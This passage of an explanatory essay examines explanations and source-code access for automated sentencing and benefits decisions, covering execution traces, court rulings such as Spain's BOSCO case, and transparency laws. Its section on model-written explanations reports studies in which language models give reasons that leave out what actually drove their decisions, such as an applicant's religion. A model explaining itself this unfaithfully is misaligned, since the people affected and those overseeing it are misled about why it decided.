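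Line 8 depends on lines 2 and 3, because one of the safety valve's conditions concerns the man's criminal record. A full trace would list all five conditions and the facts that satisfied each. If someone had typed 450 days instead of 45, the lawyer could follow the mistake from the man's record to the loss of the two-level reduction.

A trace can be wrong if a programmer writes its text separately from the calculation. The code might add four levels while the label still reads "+2". To prevent this, the program should print the numbers it calculates with, including the running total. A jump from 30 to 34 would then expose the error. The trace also does not show why the judge answered "yes" in line 7, so the judge has to give reasons for finding that dealing was one of the main uses of the flat.

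### Explanations that a model writes afterwards

A language model could turn these ten lines into a letter that most defendants would find easier to read. That is quite different from asking a model to explain a result when there is no trace or the model doesn't use it.

*Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (Pasquale and Malgieri, 2024) describes a hypothetical program that scores disability claims by comparing their wording with past claims. An applicant might lose 50 points for being able to walk, but only 25 if she needs a walker. With enough such adjustments and exceptions, nobody could give a coherent reason for the total. The agency might then ask a chatbot to write an opinion in the style of its earlier decisions.

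Pasquale and Malgieri argue that this would violate due process, because the chatbot would compose reasons to fit a result it had not produced. They would allow scores to speed up urgent approvals, but never to deny a plausible claim. They also argue that language models merely predict the next word and cannot apply law to facts. That argument looks weak given what current models can do, but the main objection doesn't depend on it, because even a very capable chatbot would be explaining a calculation that it had not performed and had no record of.

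People also invent reasons after the fact. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the researchers had secretly switched. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed accepting AI-written opinions if experts cannot distinguish them from human judges' opinions. But experts could approve a well-written opinion without learning what determined the result. Pasquale and Malgieri add that writing an opinion can make a judge reconsider the decision, whereas a chatbot asked to defend a fixed score cannot change it.

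The case is less clear when the same model makes the decision and explains it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do next, with other models standing in for the people. Each of 18 models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answers. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

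(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. The actual reductions ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that models have some access to how they decide.

But all five models made wrong predictions after 5–15% of the explanations. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

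In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues looked for influences that models leave out of their reasoning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other, so a rejected applicant who read only the stated reasons would have tried to reduce his debts.

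Better models may reduce the problem, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change, then tested whether it did. Success rose by 12 points with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models but no clear trend among the commercial ones.

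An explanation can also be true but of little use. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 models explain decisions made by rule programs, including one for American public housing. One family had assets over the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to bar them. The small model Gemma-4-12B correctly explained that their assets were too high, but if they had reduced their assets and reapplied, they would have been refused again because of the home.

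When a refusal had several grounds, the share of explanations that mentioned enough facts for the person to change the result ranged from 23% to 99% across models. The leading commercial models scored 92–99%. This measure is generous, since an explanation passes even if it doesn't say which facts to change or how.

An execution trace can have the same defect. Many programs stop at the first reason to refuse:

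```
if assets > 100000:
    return "refused: assets over the limit"
if owns_suitable_home:
    return "refused: owns a suitable home"
```

Suppose a benefits program stops at the first ground for refusal, and a family would fail two tests. The program never runs the second test, so its trace would accurately record what it did but still mislead the family into thinking they had failed only one. A benefits program should therefore test every ground for refusal before it gives its answer.

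Software can also check the letters themselves. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) used a language model to turn California's food-stamp rules into logic. It then used a solver to test whether the agency's stated reasons could justify the result under those rules in 50 disputed cases from the state's published appeal decisions. Some explanations that looked complete failed, which means the reasons given did not support the decisions, though the decisions themselves may have been right. An agency that lets a model draft its letters could run a similar check before sending them and compare every figure and legal citation with the trace.

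### The European standard for an explanation

European law already requires some explanations to match the process behind the decision. The main ruling is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too poor. The assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, then gave her information that suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice how much explanation she could demand.

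The Court of Justice ruled that under the GDPR, a person subject to a fully automated decision can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so that they can contest the decision. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of their data the system used. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. A company could not excuse itself by pointing to the system's complexity. For a credit profile, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

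A guideline calculator could meet this standard with a short letter, attaching the trace for the lawyer. The letter would give the man with the flat his range, 108–135 months, and the ranges he would have had without the finding about the flat (87–108 months) and without the safety valve (135–168 months). The program can calculate these alternatives by rerunning his case with one fact changed. An agency could do the same with a model that decides cases, but it would need many runs to separate the effect of the changed fact from chance. A fluent letter not based on the calculation would fail the standard because it would not describe the procedure actually applied.

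The ruling would not directly help an American defendant. Even in Europe, it covers only fully automated decisions, so it would not apply when a judge consults a calculator but still decides the sentence. European criminal courts and police also follow separate data-protection rules.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the court or the data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

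## Secrecy claims and how courts have ruled on access to code

Agencies that refuse to release source code cite trade secrets, copyright, security, privacy, and the risk that people will game the rules. Each of these grounds can justify withholding some software. They are mostly weak for a program whose rules only restate published law, but such a program may contain other things that deserve protection.

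### What there is to protect in a rule program

A trade secret must be valuable because competitors don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it from them. The weights in a commercial risk score can meet both conditions, but the two levels that the federal sentencing guidelines add for drug premises cannot, because the manual is public. A company might still have a secret method of searching millions of records quickly, and an agency could withhold that part of the code.

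Secrecy claims are harder to judge when they cover an interpretation of the law. Suppose a company's lawyers spent weeks working out how the safety valve treats old convictions and put their answer into a sentencing calculator. Competitors would pay for that answer, but the calculator also applies it to defendants, who can't object to an interpretation they have never seen.

Copyright protects the way a programmer wrote the code but leaves everyone free to use the legal rule behind it. Because it mainly restricts copying, it is a better reason to stop someone from republishing a program than to stop an expert from reading it in the agency's office. Some agencies have no copyright to assert, because American law gives none to works that federal employees produce as part of their jobs. A contractor or a state government may still own the copyright in code it writes.

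Source code can help an attacker break into a system, so an agency has good reason to withhold passwords, network addresses and perhaps the code that controls logins. The code that computes a guideline range needs none of these. It takes a few facts and returns two numbers, and the agency can keep it in separate files and release only those files.

Disclosing code creates a risk of gaming only when the code contains something the law doesn't reveal, such as the signs that prompt a tax audit. If a benefits program applies a published income limit and also selects certain applicants for inspection, the agency has a reason to withhold only the selection rule.

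Privacy is the weakest of the five here. The code contains the rule for disabled applicants but not their names. Personal data can get in if programmers copy real cases into their test files, but the agency can replace those cases with invented ones. A trained model is different, because it may reproduce parts of its training data.

### Spain's electricity discount

Spain's government relied on several of these grounds for seven years to keep a program called BOSCO secret. BOSCO checks who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on household electricity bills. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's Supreme Court, ordered its release in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), which also describes how the program works. An electricity company enters details of the applicant and the household. BOSCO then reports whether the applicant meets the requirements, or that it could not carry out the check. The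 company has to follow the result. BOSCO gives no reason when it finds that an applicant doesn't qualify.

Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. According to *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, an article by the Free Software Foundation Europe, about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. These figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, since many eligible people may never have applied. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, had warned that nearly two million households would miss out unless the government simplified the process and explained it properly.

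In 2018 Civio and the Spanish markets regulator built an online calculator that let people check whether they qualified and filled in the forms for them. Several people whose applications had failed contacted Civio, including a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. As FSFE explains, she was entitled to the discount as a widow and pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

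A separate calculator can show someone that a refusal looks wrong, but not what the official program did. Civio says in *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* that it was able to prove BOSCO's errors because it had obtained design documents from the ministry. It had asked in September 2018 for the technical specification, the test results, the source code and anything else that explained the program. The ministry didn't reply, which counts as a refusal in Spain. In February 2019 the national Transparency Council ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected by copyright.

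The ministry then handed over a description of the program's functions and a set of test cases with the expected results. Civio reported that BOSCO was denying the discount to widows and asking large families for a consent that the regulations did not require. Outsiders could find these important errors without the code because the errors were visible in the design. They could not have found mistakes in code that failed to follow a correct design, and Civio went to court for the source code.

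It lost twice. In December 2021 a court in Madrid reasoned that BOSCO was only a tool within an administrative procedure, and that applicants could challenge the decision itself, whose legality depended on the regulations. The judge thought the two documents already showed how the program worked. He also accepted expert evidence that releasing the code would help attackers exploit flaws its developers had not yet found, and so reach databases recording people's disabilities or experience of domestic violence.

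The National Court upheld this in April 2024. It considered copyright a sufficient reason by itself and repeated the security argument. The ministry's technical report had warned that intruders might mine cryptocurrency on government computers. Civio replied that it wanted to understand the program, and the code should not contain the passwords to the tax and social security databases anyway. By then the Transparency Council had changed its mind about such requests, and withdrew from the case.

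On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo reversed both decisions. It agreed with the government that BOSCO was neither a regulation nor an administrative act, so copyright applied. But Spain's transparency law requires an agency to weigh its reason for secrecy against the public interest in access. Copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment. The state had written BOSCO for a public purpose, because the electricity regulations called for it, and was not competing in a market. The judges found that the mere risk of unauthorised use could not outweigh the public's interest in checking who gets help with their bills.

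The judges also rejected the security argument. They had to accept the finding that disclosure created some risk, because appeals at this level concern only law. But the government's experts had described a risk that comes with disclosing any program. If that risk justified refusal, nobody could ever obtain source code under the transparency law. The judges added that outside scrutiny can also reveal weaknesses, and that the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app. The privacy argument failed because BOSCO's code contains no applicants' data.

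The Tribunal Supremo also rejected the idea that the design documents were enough. The documents described what the program should do, but Civio needed the code to check exactly whether the program's instructions followed the regulations.

How far this ruling extends is debatable. Civio reads it as covering any program that public bodies use in ways that affect citizens. The judges were more cautious, holding that transparency may sometimes require access to source code. They relied on several facts about BOSCO: it decided automatically, gave no reasons for a refusal, determined a social benefit and belonged to the state, and no independent authority supervised such programs. A sentencing calculator that prints every step and advises a judge would differ from BOSCO in two of these respects, though a defendant would have more at stake than a benefit applicant. If a private company owned the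 code, the copyright argument against disclosure would also be stronger.

The judgment mentions conditions that could reduce the risk of misuse. An agency could forbid the recipient to share the code or use it for other purposes, require a signed undertaking, or impose a duty of confidentiality. The final order contains none of these. This matters because a group like Civio would struggle to warn applicants about a faulty line of code if it had promised to keep the code confidential.

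Although Civio won the case, the ministry still hadn't delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's account of that year, and Civio made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, which collects the documents in the case, ends its timeline with the judgment and lists no source code. What is known about BOSCO's errors therefore comes from the documents released in 2019 and from applicants' complaints. The delay is not unusual in Spain, where Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 at regional and local level.

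### France, Italy and the Netherlands

Civio had to go to court to establish a right of access to source code, but France provides one by statute. The Digital Republic Act of 2016 lists source code among the administrative documents that people can request, with exceptions for matters such as security and commercial secrets. FSFE notes that French courts have still blocked access in some cases. The act also gives people a right to an explanation, which they can use without reading code. An agency that uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone must tell them so and, on request, explain which data the algorithm used, how it weighted them and how much it contributed to the decision.

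Parcoursup, the national system for university admissions, exposed a gap in these rules. In 2018 the government published the code of the central program, which matches applicants with places. But that program depends on each university's rankings, and some universities used their own formulas to sort thousands of applications. A student union, UNEF, asked the University of the Antilles for its formula and the code. In February 2019 an administrative court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to release them. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned that order in June, because a special admissions law let only applicants ask about the criteria, and only after a decision.

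UNEF challenged that law before the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether French statutes are constitutional. In April 2020 the council upheld the restriction but added a duty to inform the public. After each admissions round, every institution must publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on an algorithm to apply them. A rejected applicant could therefore read all of the national code without learning why a university had ranked her 900th. A defendant would face the same problem if a court published its sentencing calculator but kept secret the program that supplied the criminal history points.

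The Constitutional Council had set a stricter limit in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that let agencies make more decisions entirely by algorithm. If an agency can't explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not base an individual decision on that algorithm alone. The agency must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it reached its result. The council therefore barred agencies from relying solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

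An AI-written rule program can satisfy this limit because its rules stay fixed until somebody installs a new version, which an official can approve first. An AI agent that corrected the program and put it into service unchecked would violate the limit. An agency would arguably also violate it by letting a commercial language model decide cases by itself while the provider updated the model without notice.

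Italy's Council of State went further than Spain's judges in treating software as law. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a program to assign teachers to posts around the country. The program sent some teachers far from home and gave the places they wanted to lower-ranked colleagues, and the ministry could not explain why. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State held that such an algorithm is a general administrative rule, written by people even though a machine applies it. The court also held that those affected must be able to find out who created the algorithm, how it reaches a decision and what data and priorities it uses, and that a court must be able to review all of this.

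In judgment 8472 that December, the same court ruled that a company supplying software for the exercise of public authority accepts the transparency that comes with it, and so cannot rely on confidentiality. This is almost the opposite of the Wisconsin case, where Loomis had to accept a company's secrecy. The Italian reasoning also applies whether the state or a company owns the code, which resolves a difficulty that the Spanish ruling leaves open.

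The Dutch AERIUS ruling of May 2017 dealt with the information people need besides code. AERIUS calculates how much nitrogen from a farm, road or factory will settle on protected nature reserves, and officials used it when granting permits. The country's highest administrative court worried that the program would be a black box to anyone challenging a permit. It required the ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind AERIUS in full, in good time and without waiting for a request.

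AERIUS models a physical process, so its code would have been of little use without the emissions data and assumptions. A sentencing calculator relies on less data, but writing one still involves choices. Under the Dutch approach, the agency would have to publish its interpretation of the provision on old convictions without waiting for a request, and a lawyer could dispute that interpretation without reading the code.

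Dutch judges have been less receptive to a request for code that isn't used to make decisions about people. According to FSFE, one of its volunteers, Jos van den Oever, asked parliament for the source code of Debat Direct, an app for watching debates, because he couldn't run the app on his devices. He lost in court.

### Defendants and the public in the United States

Civio did not need to have applied for a discount to ask for BOSCO's code. An American defendant, by contrast, normally asks for code because the prosecution is using a program's result against him. The two routes give access to different people and on different terms:

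| | Public right to information | Disclosure to a party in a case |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Usually anyone | The defendant or another party |
| What they must show | Usually nothing; the agency has to justify a refusal | Why the code matters to the case |
| Who sees the code | The requester, and often everyone else | Lawyers and approved experts |
| What they may say about it | Usually anything, though copyright may limit copying | Only what the court's order allows |

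The leading decision for defendants is *State v. Pickett* (2021), from a New Jersey appeal court. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett with murder after a shooting in Jersey City and relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program that interprets mixtures of several people's DNA. Before the judge decided whether to admit the results, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so their experts could test the program's reliability.

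The company's founder objected that the code was a trade secret and was about 170,000 lines long. He estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The company was willing to let experts inspect it under supervision and take handwritten notes if they accepted liability of a million dollars for a breach. The defence considered these terms unworkable.

The appeal court ordered disclosure but protected the company's secrets with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. It told trial judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from expert testimony, how specific the request is, and how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property. They may also consider other facts particular to the case. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeal court had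 refused to order disclosure of the same software's code because the defendant had not shown enough need for it to overcome the trade-secret privilege.

*Pickett* helps a defendant who faces a sentencing calculator, but the comparison isn't exact. The New Jersey judges were deciding how to test new scientific evidence before a trial, and rules of evidence are looser at sentencing. Because a calculator's rules are public, its owner has little to keep secret, but the prosecution can also argue that the defense lawyer can work out the range from the manual and so doesn't need the code. That argument fails when the lawyer's result differs from the program's and nobody can explain why.

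A protective order disadvantages people outside the case. If Pickett's experts found a fault, the order might stop them from describing it in public, and a defendant in another county would have to hire experts and make a new request for the code. In the New York DNA case, outsiders could examine the software only after the judge lifted the restrictions. An order can reduce this problem by protecting the code while letting experts publish the errors they find in it.

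Members of the public can request federal agencies' code under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). One of its exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use. A company no longer has to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, at least if it normally keeps the information private and gave it to the government on the understanding that it would stay private.

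That exemption does not require judges to weigh secrecy against the public interest, the step that decided BOSCO. A requester can still argue, under a 2016 amendment, that the agency must reasonably foresee some harm from release. The exemption doesn't protect code that an agency's own staff wrote, since the agency did not obtain it from anyone. So an agency that has a language model draft a calculator in-house may have fewer grounds for refusal than one that buys the same calculator from a company. However, FOIA does not apply to the federal courts, and state laws govern access to state calculators such as Maryland's.

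The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has sued the government under FOIA for records about an AI pilot in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. The pilot, called WISeR, began in six states in January 2026. Private companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and they earn a share of the money Medicare saves, which gives patients a reason to ask how the systems work. Even if EFF wins everything it asks for, it may not get the companies' code, because FOIA covers only records that the agency has or controls, and the code may never have left the companies' computers.

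If one of these systems helped refuse a patient's treatment, the patient could appeal and ask why. EFF can ask whether anyone tested the system before it affected thousands of patients. Neither request can replace the other, because the patient may see details that the public can't, while EFF can publish what it receives.

### When nobody wrote the code

If a language model had written BOSCO, the Spanish government might have had no copyright to assert. The law on this point is clearest in the United States, where a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work must have a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The same year, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded in part 2 of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts alone generally don't give a person enough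 control over the output to make them its author. A person can still own the copyright in the parts they wrote and in their creative changes to the output or arrangement of it.

If a programmer asks a model for a sentencing calculator and accepts the 3,000 lines it produces, she probably owns no copyright in them in the United States. If she then rewrites 400 lines and reorganises the rest, she may own the rewritten lines and the new arrangement, but anyone can copy the other lines. Even the lines she wrote may have little protection where the sentencing guidelines leave hardly any choice in how to write them. There are few sensible ways to write `level = level + 2`, and copyright does not protect the only practical way of expressing a rule, because that would give its owner a monopoly on the rule itself.

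In the EU, copyright protects a program that is its author's own intellectual creation, which lawyers generally take to require a person's creative choices. British law, by contrast, has since 1988 protected computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author. The British government has consulted on removing that protection. While it lasts, a British ministry has a stronger copyright claim to AI-written code than an American or Spanish agency would.

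Losing copyright would remove one ground for refusing access to code but leave the others. The Spanish government would still have raised its security argument, and a company could still claim a trade secret, because trade secret protection does not depend on who or what created the information. A company could even become more secretive, because it could no longer release its code and rely on copyright to sue anyone who copied it. Its main protection would be to show the code only to people who sign an agreement.

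Such a company would still have to prove that its code was a secret worth protecting. American federal law does not protect information as a trade secret if others can readily ascertain it by proper means. If a competitor could use a language model to build a working calculator from the public guidelines within hours, most of the code would have little value as a secret. The company's test cases, its record of disputed interpretations and the corrections it has made over years of use could be worth much more. Using an AI service that may store and reuse the code could also weaken the claim, though sending the code to a provider that promises confidentiality should be compatible with keeping it secret.

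A defendant cannot rely on a model's rewrite of the calculator in place of the court's code. The new version might use a different interpretation of a provision, just as models differed in their interpretations of EU law. The original code can therefore be the only way to find out which interpretation added three years to a defendant's range, even if that code would be almost worthless to a competitor.

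## Policies for programs that help decide sentences and benefits

Suing for a program's code can take years, and a protective order may stop the winner from telling anyone else what it contains. Legislatures and government departments have also made general rules for automated decisions, which can be compared by what each would give a particular defendant. Suppose a language model wrote the calculator in the case of the man with the cocaine flat, and the calculator looked up the drug-premises rule under its old paragraph number, added four levels instead of two, and printed 135–168 months instead of 108–135. To get this corrected, he needs to see the step that went wrong and reach someone with the power to fix it. Most of the rules don't cover sentencing, so someone who loses benefits through a similar mistake often has more protection than he does.

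### Publishing the program or its records

Idaho law lets the public inspect risk assessment tools, but only those used in decisions about bail. It took effect on 1 July 2019 and was the first such state law, according to *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which campaigns for open algorithms. Under the current text, in Counsel Stack's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026), the public may inspect, audit and test everything the builder used to build or validate a pretrial tool. If a court has considered such a tool, each party to the case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. In a lawsuit, the builder can't use a trade-secret claim to block discovery of the tool's development records, according to PocketLaw's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools*.

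The definition in FindLaw's *Pretrial risk assessment tools* (2024) covers tools that recommend bail or release conditions based on risk, even if they only use a grid or schedule. A simple rule program could therefore qualify, but a sentencing calculator could not. If Idaho extended the law to sentencing, a defendant could see that the program had added four levels for the flat. The records of how an AI-written program was built would arguably include the specification, the test cases and the instructions the agency gave the model.

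The statute doesn't mention source code, although the original bill did. The bill's sponsor writes in Law360's *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* that the first version would have opened the code and underlying data to researchers and the public. It would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias before anyone used it. A defence lawyer can still argue that "documents, data, records, and information" include the code, but a court would have to agree.

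Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. The Treasury Board, which sets rules for the federal administration, issued it in 2019 and has amended it several times. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rule-based systems, so it applies whether a person or a language model wrote the rules. Before launching a system, the department must answer a questionnaire that places it at one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting the effects of its decisions could be for people. The department must publish the result. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

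The directive also requires notice, a meaningful explanation of each decision, and the release of custom source code that the government owns, with exceptions for sensitive material. A Canadian benefits claimant could use the explanation to find a faulty step in their own case, and an outside programmer could use the code to find the same fault in everyone's case. Like the French right to request code, these requirements help people who aren't party to a lawsuit. But the directive doesn't bind the courts, so it would not help a defendant at sentencing.

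New York City considered a much shorter rule in 2017. Kagan's *A Case for Clarity In the Age of Algorithmic Injustice* describes a 71-word bill by council member James Vacca. It would have applied to city agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. The agencies would have had four months to publish their source code and let anyone submit data and see the result. Vacca wanted to know, for example, how a computer assigned people to public housing.

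The city's technology department urged caution, and a technology trade group suggested there might be better solutions. The council dropped both duties and set up a task force to recommend, within 18 months, how people could get explanations. Agencies did not have to follow its recommendations. Kagan prefers the revised law in one respect, because it moves the work of explaining a system from the public to the people who run it. She had tried reading the published code of an internet router and learned almost nothing about how it worked.

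The objection to relying on code alone is fair, but the bill's second duty would have avoided it by letting claimants change one answer at a time and see the result without reading code. If the city had kept only that duty, people could have tested the rules for benefits and housing much as a defence lawyer can use Maryland's stand-alone calculator. The bill would still not have helped the man with the flat, because it covered city agencies and not courts.

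### Notice, reasons and a chance to contest

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR (the British version of the EU's data-protection regulation) has given people rights when a computer makes a significant decision about them by itself. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) lists these as the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, even if the software strongly influenced the outcome. The EU's right to an explanation, which the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling interpreted, has a similar limit.

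If our defendant were in Britain, Article 22C would not apply, because a judge who consults a calculator and then chooses a sentence is meaningfully involved. In any case, a separate part of British data-protection law covers much of criminal justice.

Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must find out whether the system is suitable and reliable. The argument draws on an older rule about how officials make decisions, from the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. An education minister had ordered a local council to go ahead with a school reform because he doubted that it could select grammar-school pupils in time without the teachers' help. Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable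 selection without the teachers.

This duty could help a prisoner if the prison had never checked its release-date calculator against correctly calculated cases. It would help less if the prison had tested the calculator badly, because courts let the authority decide how much to investigate and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with what it knew. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it can adapt, because information about a system's reliability matters more as officials rely more on the system.

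Colorado's new law gives people rights even when an official makes the final decision. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), replacing a 2024 act that had never taken effect. As of 20 November, the new law was still due to start on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Enforcement may come later because the AI company xAI has challenged the law, and a federal court order of 27 April bars the state's attorney general from starting enforcement until the rules are complete and the court has ruled in that case (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note*, 2026).

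The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions in seven fields, which include employment, housing and "essential government services and public benefits" but not sentencing. After an unfavourable decision, the organisation that used the software has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the software played. The person affected can ask for the software's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of the personal data it used. They can also correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", have a human reconsider the decision.

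It is less certain which public bodies must comply. The duties fall on a "person doing business in Colorado", which fits a contractor better than a welfare department. The legislature's staff expected officials to work on compliance across state agencies, which suggests the staff thought agencies were covered. For the courts, they mentioned only a possible increase in lawsuits. They had viewed the 2024 act differently. In a fiscal note on an earlier amendment, *HB 25B-1009* (2025), they expected that narrowing and delaying that act would reduce work for the courts' probation division.

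Most of the new law may not apply to Medicaid either. The law exempts organisations that the federal health-privacy statute covers, and that statute counts Medicaid programs as health plans. The law might therefore do little today for the women with cancer who lost Medicaid because of Colorado's faulty benefits software. Someone who was wrongly refused food stamps by the same software would have a better claim under it.

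In August 2026, the attorney general's draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have required a letter giving such a person specific reasons. A reference to "internal standards or policies" would not have been enough, and the letter would have had to disclose any fact that led to automatic refusal. In the food-stamp case, that fact was the applicant's past drug problems. A legal-aid lawyer could then have compared the stated reason with the Colorado statute that prohibited such refusals and found the faulty rule without seeing any code.

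The draft also separated two kinds of human review. If the program had worked as intended but lacked important information, the reviewer would consider the new evidence. If the program itself had malfunctioned, the review could include correcting it and running the case again. The reviewer could not use automated decision software in the review and had to give written reasons. These provisions would have suited a claimant whose benefits had been miscalculated, but they didn't require the organisation to reopen the cases of other people affected by the same fault.

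An interim draft replaced this one on 6 October, and the department held a hearing on it on 26 October. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules. On behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that several provisions went beyond the statute. He asked the department to confirm that the rules did not cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, arguing that these tools exercise no discretion.

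That exclusion would remove the programs whose errors are easiest to correct. The August draft gave the example of a housing applicant refused because her income was above a $75,000 limit, and required the organisation to tell her so. Software that has no discretion can still use the wrong limit, and if it had done so here, that letter would have exposed the mistake.

The statute excludes "calculators", along with spell-checkers, firewalls and databases, and an agency might argue that this exclusion covers its benefits calculator. The other items are general-purpose tools, so a court could reasonably read "calculators" to mean devices for doing sums, not programs that contain eligibility rules. Even if the agency lost, the claimant would not get the source code, because the law protects trade secrets, and could not sue under the law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

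### Requiring a person to decide

Other laws rely on the decision-maker to catch mistakes. Since July 2025, Virginia has required a person to make decisions about bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and has let defendants object to an AI tool's recommendation. A 2024 Utah law bars courts from relying solely on an algorithm or risk score for such decisions. Even if these state laws applied in federal court, they would do little to help the man with the flat. A judge who saw the range of 135–168 months, considered the man's circumstances and chose 140 months would have made the decision personally and would not have relied solely on the calculator.

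The protection therefore depends on whether judges and officials notice when a computer is wrong. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that called for human oversight. He concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed tool look safe. He proposed that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

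An experiment shows how an aid can make people less watchful. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer that alerted them to events. When the computer failed to flag an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the gauges, which were accurate. Students in a simulated flight are very different from judges in a courtroom, but Colorado's caseworkers missed the errors of their benefits system in much the same way.

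Evidence from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. A technical fault made the county's software show staff some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Staff also had other information, including the caller's report and the family's records.

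A judge who receives only a sentencing range has no information about the arithmetic behind it. Both judges in the Supreme Court's cases on miscalculated ranges imposed sentences without noticing the error, although each had a presentence report. Judges can use their experience to decide whether a defendant deserves leniency, but not to detect that a program has looked up the wrong paragraph. For that, they need to see the steps or a second result from someone who did the calculation separately.

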